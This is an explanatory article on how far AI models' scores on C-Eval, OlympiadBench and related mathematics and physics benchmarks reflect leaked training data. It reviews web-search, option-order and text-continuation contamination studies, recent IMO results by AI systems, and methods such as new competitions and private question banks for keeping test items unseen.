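The IMO has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs. In 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google DeepMind had its result officially certified. Other models tested that year in *MathArena* (2025), a project that evaluates models on new competitions, scored below 40%.

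Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, according to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which covers five models. The problems came out after the models' training data ended. A complete proof earned seven points, and a proof missing an essential step earned none. Another AI model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The weaker models never solved Problem 3 in 18 runs.

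The software used to run a model also affected its score. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points with its developer's agent software and 32.0 with AutoFyn, enough to move it up a medal band. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a Chinese company's model also got a perfect score that July.

A system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models entered officially and scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). The AI graders had given credit for its proofs of those two problems, both during the search for solutions and in a separate check afterwards. AI models could now grade OlympiadBench's proof problems, which nobody could score automatically in 2024, but this result suggests they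 would pass some bad proofs.

A model that can prove every result on a new IMO paper should find most of the final answers in OlympiadBench's mathematics problems. The best models have therefore probably saturated the text-only mathematics part, and they may lose as many marks to faulty reference answers as to hard problems. The IMO results are much weaker evidence about the physics problems, most of which have images.

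Physics benchmarks in general have also become easy for these models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked the grading on six of them, including PHYBench, and concluded that published scores greatly understate what the best models can do. Faults in the benchmarks' materials accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited. On PHYBench, most of the errors came from the grading. If OlympiadBench's physics answers are as unreliable as the sample of 36 suggests, even a model that solved every problem would score well below 100%.

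## Whether the questions were already in the training data

The C-Eval team preferred mock and local exams, kept the test answers private, and took most of the questions from PDF and Word files, which web crawlers collect less reliably than ordinary web pages.

OlympiadBench takes almost the opposite approach. It says its data come "exclusively from official sources", and that this makes leakage much less likely. This argument is weak because an official source makes the text more trustworthy but doesn't remove other copies, and olympiad problems circulate on forums for years. The OlympiadBench team also published the answers, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident.

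The word "exclusively" is also hard to reconcile with the fact that Wisdom Way AI Lab supplied questions for the Gaokao-level part. If these were unofficial mock questions, they were probably less likely than the olympiad problems to be in training data.

### C-Eval questions on the open web

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked how much of C-Eval was already online in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*. They combined each question with its correct answer and searched Bing for the combined text. For example, a multiple-choice question about the flaw in Anderson's ACT theory became a sentence stating that some people considered the theory untestable.

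When Bing found a matching page, they checked whether the page was also in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and for Meta's first LLaMA models, so there was a fair chance that a model had been trained on a page in the archive.

They counted a page as a match if it scored above 0.75 on METEOR recall, a measure designed for comparing machine translations with human ones. Roughly, the page had to contain three quarters of the query's words in about the same order, so a copy with small changes in wording could still match.

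Of the 1,346 questions in C-Eval's validation split, 616 (45.8%) had a match, and for 547 of those the page also gave the answer. C-Eval's match rate was the highest among six benchmarks, compared with 29.1% for MMLU and 1.1% for Winogrande, whose makers wrote its questions from scratch. Taking questions from PDF and Word files evidently did not keep them off the searchable web. Li and colleagues attribute the matches to the way people share and discuss exam questions.

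They then gave the questions to five small models, with five solved examples in each prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Developer | Questions without a match | Questions matched with their answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 01.AI | 67.18 | 81.17 | +13.99 |
| Qwen 7B | Alibaba | 56.19 | 62.89 | +6.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | Baichuan | 55.08 | 58.87 | +3.79 |
| Llama-2 7B | Meta | 31.35 | 33.64 | +2.29 |
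| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 47.15 | 46.07 | −1.08 |

With 730 questions in one group and 547 in the other, chance alone can easily produce a five-point gap. Only Yi's gap is clearly larger than that, though Qwen's is slightly larger.

The effect on a model's overall score is also smaller than the 14-point gap, because more than half the questions had no match. Yi scored 80.03% on all the matched questions, with or without answers, which implies about 73% on the whole split. If leaks caused the entire gap, they raised Yi's score by about six points and Qwen's by two and a half.

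### Did the models learn from those pages?

Developers filter what they collect from the web, so a question found there may not be in a model's training data. Searching the web can still be a good substitute for searching the data. For Llama 2, the estimates by Li and colleagues were 8.3% on HellaSwag, an English test of common sense, and 9.7% on MMLU, close to Meta's own figures of 8.4% and 11%. No Chinese developer had published a comparable figure for C-Eval that Li and colleagues could check theirs against.

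The matched questions might also be easier. Llama-2 and Mistral learned mostly from English text, and neither did noticeably better on the matched questions, which counts against this explanation. But Llama-2 was close to guessing, so it would hardly have benefited from easier questions. Some questions can also be easy only for a model that has read a lot of Chinese. Well-known facts about Chinese history appear on many pages, so a model can learn them without seeing the exam question, and exams probably ask about those facts most. Some of Yi's advantage may come from having learned such facts this way.

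The study covers only the validation split, whose answers are public. The search ran until October 2023, five months after C-Eval came out, so some matches may be copies of C-Eval itself. The test split should have fewer such matches, though its source exams were probably about as widely available.

If leaks affected mainly the validation split, models should score higher on it than on the test split. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) reports both scores for six models, with and without solved examples. All 12 validation scores are higher, by 1.1 to 5.1 points. This fits the leak explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the models are closely related and all answered the same 1,346 questions. A slightly easier validation split would also have raised every validation score. GPT-4's validation and test scores in 2023 were almost equal.

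### What private answers cannot prevent

Keeping the test answers private stops developers from copying C-Eval's answer key. But if a school posted one of the source mock exams online with its solutions, a model could still learn the questions and answers from that page.

The test questions have to be public because developers run their own models on them. A developer could ask a stronger model for the answers and train on those, or collect thousands of practice questions on the same syllabus. Such practice may teach a model chemistry or law, but it may also teach it the habits of Chinese exam writers, which would raise its C-Eval score more than it would improve the model's general ability.

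Deleting exact copies of the questions from the training data helps only partly. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic text based on the questions can remain.

Because C-Eval's test answers are private, independent testing platforms calculate scores on the validation split, as Li and colleagues observe. Many published C-Eval scores therefore come from the less protected questions.

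### Signs of memory in the models themselves

Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, looked for leaked questions by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the same question with its answer options in different orders, which doesn't require searching the web. Four options can appear in 24 orders. If the model hasn't trained on the questions, the benchmark's order should be the most probable for about one question in 24. If it is the most probable much more often, the model has probably trained on some of the questions.

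To test this method, they trained LLaMA2-7B on 500 MMLU questions and mixed these with 500 others. After one pass through the training questions, the test correctly identified whether a question had been used in training for 71% of the 1,000, and after ten passes for 91%. Their single-pass figures imply that the test also flagged about a fifth of the unused questions. LLaMA2 may have seen some of those in its earlier training. Another possible reason is that answer options often have a natural order. The options in C-Eval's surface integral question rise from 1/2 to 5/2, and a model might give that order a higher probability without having seen the question.

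They then applied the method to 35 open models. On C-Eval, the five with the strongest signs of leakage were all versions of Alibaba's Qwen, led by Qwen1.5-110B and Qwen2-72B. Two other Chinese models, GLM4-9B and MiniCPM3-4B, were among those with the weakest signs.

The ranking relies on a second version of the test, which allows for the possibility that someone shuffled the options before training. In the trials, that version was right only about half the time after a single training pass, no better than chance. Its results are more believable for questions that a model has seen many times. Ni and colleagues don't estimate how many points the leaks added, and the Qwen models they tested are much older than those that now score highest on C-Eval.

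*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied six small Chinese chat models using M3KE, a benchmark of 20,477 exam questions similar to C-Eval. Later versions of ChatGLM reproduced more of the missing text of questions and options than earlier ones, which suggests that the later versions had memorised more.

Rewording the questions sharply lowered some models' accuracy. In social science, Baichuan2's accuracy fell from 59.9% to 33.5% and ChatGLM3's from 57.2% to 39.7%, while that of the first ChatGLM, released before M3KE, fell only from 36.5% to 33.1%. Changing the order of the options lowered accuracy much less. A model that understands a question should still be able to answer it when it is reworded, so this looks like memorisation. But GPT-4 did the rewording, and it may have made some questions unclear or changed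 their answers. The first ChatGLM's accuracy also had less room to fall, because it started not far above guessing.

Two of their other results suggest that leaked answers alone don't explain the scores. When the researchers showed the models the options without the question, accuracy stayed between 23.5% and 31.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they trained the first ChatGLM on all of M3KE, it still generally scored below the second and third versions. The newer models had probably improved in ways that training on the test could not reproduce.

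### Comparing C-Eval with unseen questions

In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nearly 60 models over 30 months. They built a private bank of about 220,000 questions. About 78,000 came from Chinese university exams, and a language model produced the rest by altering those. Each model got a fresh sample of 1,000 questions. Since the bank was private, a model could not have trained on the team's copy.

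LLMEval-Fair reports that its model rankings differ from C-Eval's and attributes the difference to contamination. The comparison covers only six models, and the two benchmarks order four of the 15 possible pairs differently. The rank correlation is 0.657 (p = 0.156), but six models are too few to say much about how well the rankings agree. C-Eval also includes school subjects, which LLMEval-Fair does not, so some disagreement would be expected even without contamination.

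Zhang and colleagues also write that C-Eval overrates the two models that best recall its questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro. Their figures contradict this, because DeepSeek-V3 completed more C-Eval items than Doubao in a fill-in-the-blank test (136 compared with 117), yet C-Eval ranks DeepSeek-V3 two places lower than LLMEval-Fair does.

The fill-in-the-blank test itself is more informative because it also covered the private bank. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 224 items from C-Eval and 179 from the bank, and DeepSeek-V3 completed 136 and 80. Five of the six models completed more items from C-Eval, which suggests some leakage, although the same gap would appear if C-Eval's questions were easier. Only OpenAI's o3-mini completed fewer, with 45 from C-Eval and 75 from the bank. Models can evidently fill many blanks from general knowledge, so the raw C-Eval counts greatly overstate what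 they had memorised.

The main scores suggest that a model doesn't need leaked questions to do very well on Chinese exams. DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.36 out of 100 on the private bank, almost the same as its 90.1% on C-Eval, and Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro scored 93.67 on the private bank. The scales differ, since GPT-4o graded each private bank answer from 0 to 3. Even so, contamination may add a few points to a C-Eval score without being the main reason the best models exceed 90%.

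### OlympiadBench: a known risk without a direct test

The evidence on OlympiadBench is much weaker. *MathArena* lists it among the benchmarks at risk of contamination because their problems have been online for years, but shows contamination only for the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

That demonstration compared models with human contestants to account for differences in difficulty between exams. A model that matches the top 10% of people on the 2025 exam should also match roughly the top 10% on the 2024 exam. Many models scored higher than this on the 2024 exam, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an Alibaba model, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent student competition. If fame makes leaks more likely, OlympiadBench's IMO problems are probably among its most exposed.

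No one seems to have published a test of whether OlympiadBench's problems were in models' training data, but researchers have tested similar collections. Their method, from *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), checks whether a model can continue a problem's exact text from several points. In *Omni-MATH* (2024), a set of 4,428 olympiad problems from the web, the method flagged at most 31 problems (0.7%) for any model tested. *OlympicArena* (2024) reports 43 flagged problems among its own olympiad problems, and the models solved few of the ones they appeared to have seen.

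These counts are low, but the method is strict and would miss a model that had learned the key idea of a solution without remembering the wording. Remembering the wording also doesn't guarantee a right answer. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that models got some leaked MMLU questions wrong, and that removing such questions raised some models' scores.

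In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 647,000 questions and answers from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics forum. After removing any item that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with common benchmarks, they trained four small models on the rest. All four improved on OlympiadBench's English text-only mathematics problems. DeepSeekMath-7B, for example, rose from 14.5% to 24.3%.

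The models improved by an average of 6.4 points on OlympiadBench and 6.2 points on problems posted in 2024, after the training data ended. Some reworded OlympiadBench problems may have survived the filter, but if they were the main cause, the OlympiadBench gain should have been clearly larger than the gain on the newer problems. The models had probably become better at competition mathematics. These results are weak evidence of what developers of larger models put in their own training data, but they show that a higher score after training on similar problems needn't come from memorised answers.

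### Ways to keep questions unseen

The cleanest solution is to test models on new competitions. *MathArena* does this within hours or days of an exam, before developers can train on the questions. Even so, it found that eight problems from the 2025 AIME had already appeared online in similar form, though most were easy. New exams are also infrequent and contain few problems, and developers can train on those problems once the organisers publish them. OlympiadBench is much larger, but its age makes differences between models' scores harder to interpret.

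In *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2025) introduced OlymMATH, a benchmark of 350 problems in Chinese and English taken from printed magazines and textbooks. (The first author is Haoxiang Sun of Renmin University, not Sun Maosong.) They compared how well models continued the original text and reworded versions of it, since a large advantage on the original suggests that the model has memorized it. For Qwen2.5-7B, this advantage was 3.42% on OlymMATH in Chinese, compared with 10.27% on PolyMath, which draws on famous competitions.

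In English, the same model's figure for OlymMATH was 17.59%, even though the English texts were new translations that the model could hardly have seen. Something other than memory must raise the measure, so it is only a rough guide to whether a model has seen the questions. The team has also put the problems online, so taking them from printed sources will keep them out of training data only for a while.

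Forum posts provide many more problems. LiveAoPSBench, which Mahdavi and colleagues built from the same forum as their training set, has 3,863 dated problems from 2024, so a tester can limit a test to those posted after a model's training data ended. Models did worse on newer problems, with drops of 2.4% to 23.6% over 18 months, though the newer problems may have been harder.

However, people repost old problems, and 6.88% of posts from May to August 2024 overlapped with Numina, a large mathematics training set. Automatic collection also causes errors, and human checkers judged 5% of the answers wrong. Still, models' scores on LiveAoPSBench correlated strongly with their scores on OlympiadBench, so any leaks in OlympiadBench had not badly distorted the ranking of those models.

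*StudyBench* (2026) filters existing questions instead of using new ones. It keeps a problem only if Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, fails to solve it reliably in eight attempts. This removes problems whose answers the model has memorised well, along with problems that are easy for it. The filter offers less protection in tests of other models, which may have memorised different problems.

A private question bank can be large and supply a different test each time, but outsiders can't check its questions or answers. The tester must also send the questions to a company to test its model, unless the model can be downloaded. Zhang and colleagues have since released their whole bank so that others can reproduce their work. Future models can train on it, so it now has the same weakness as C-Eval's validation split.
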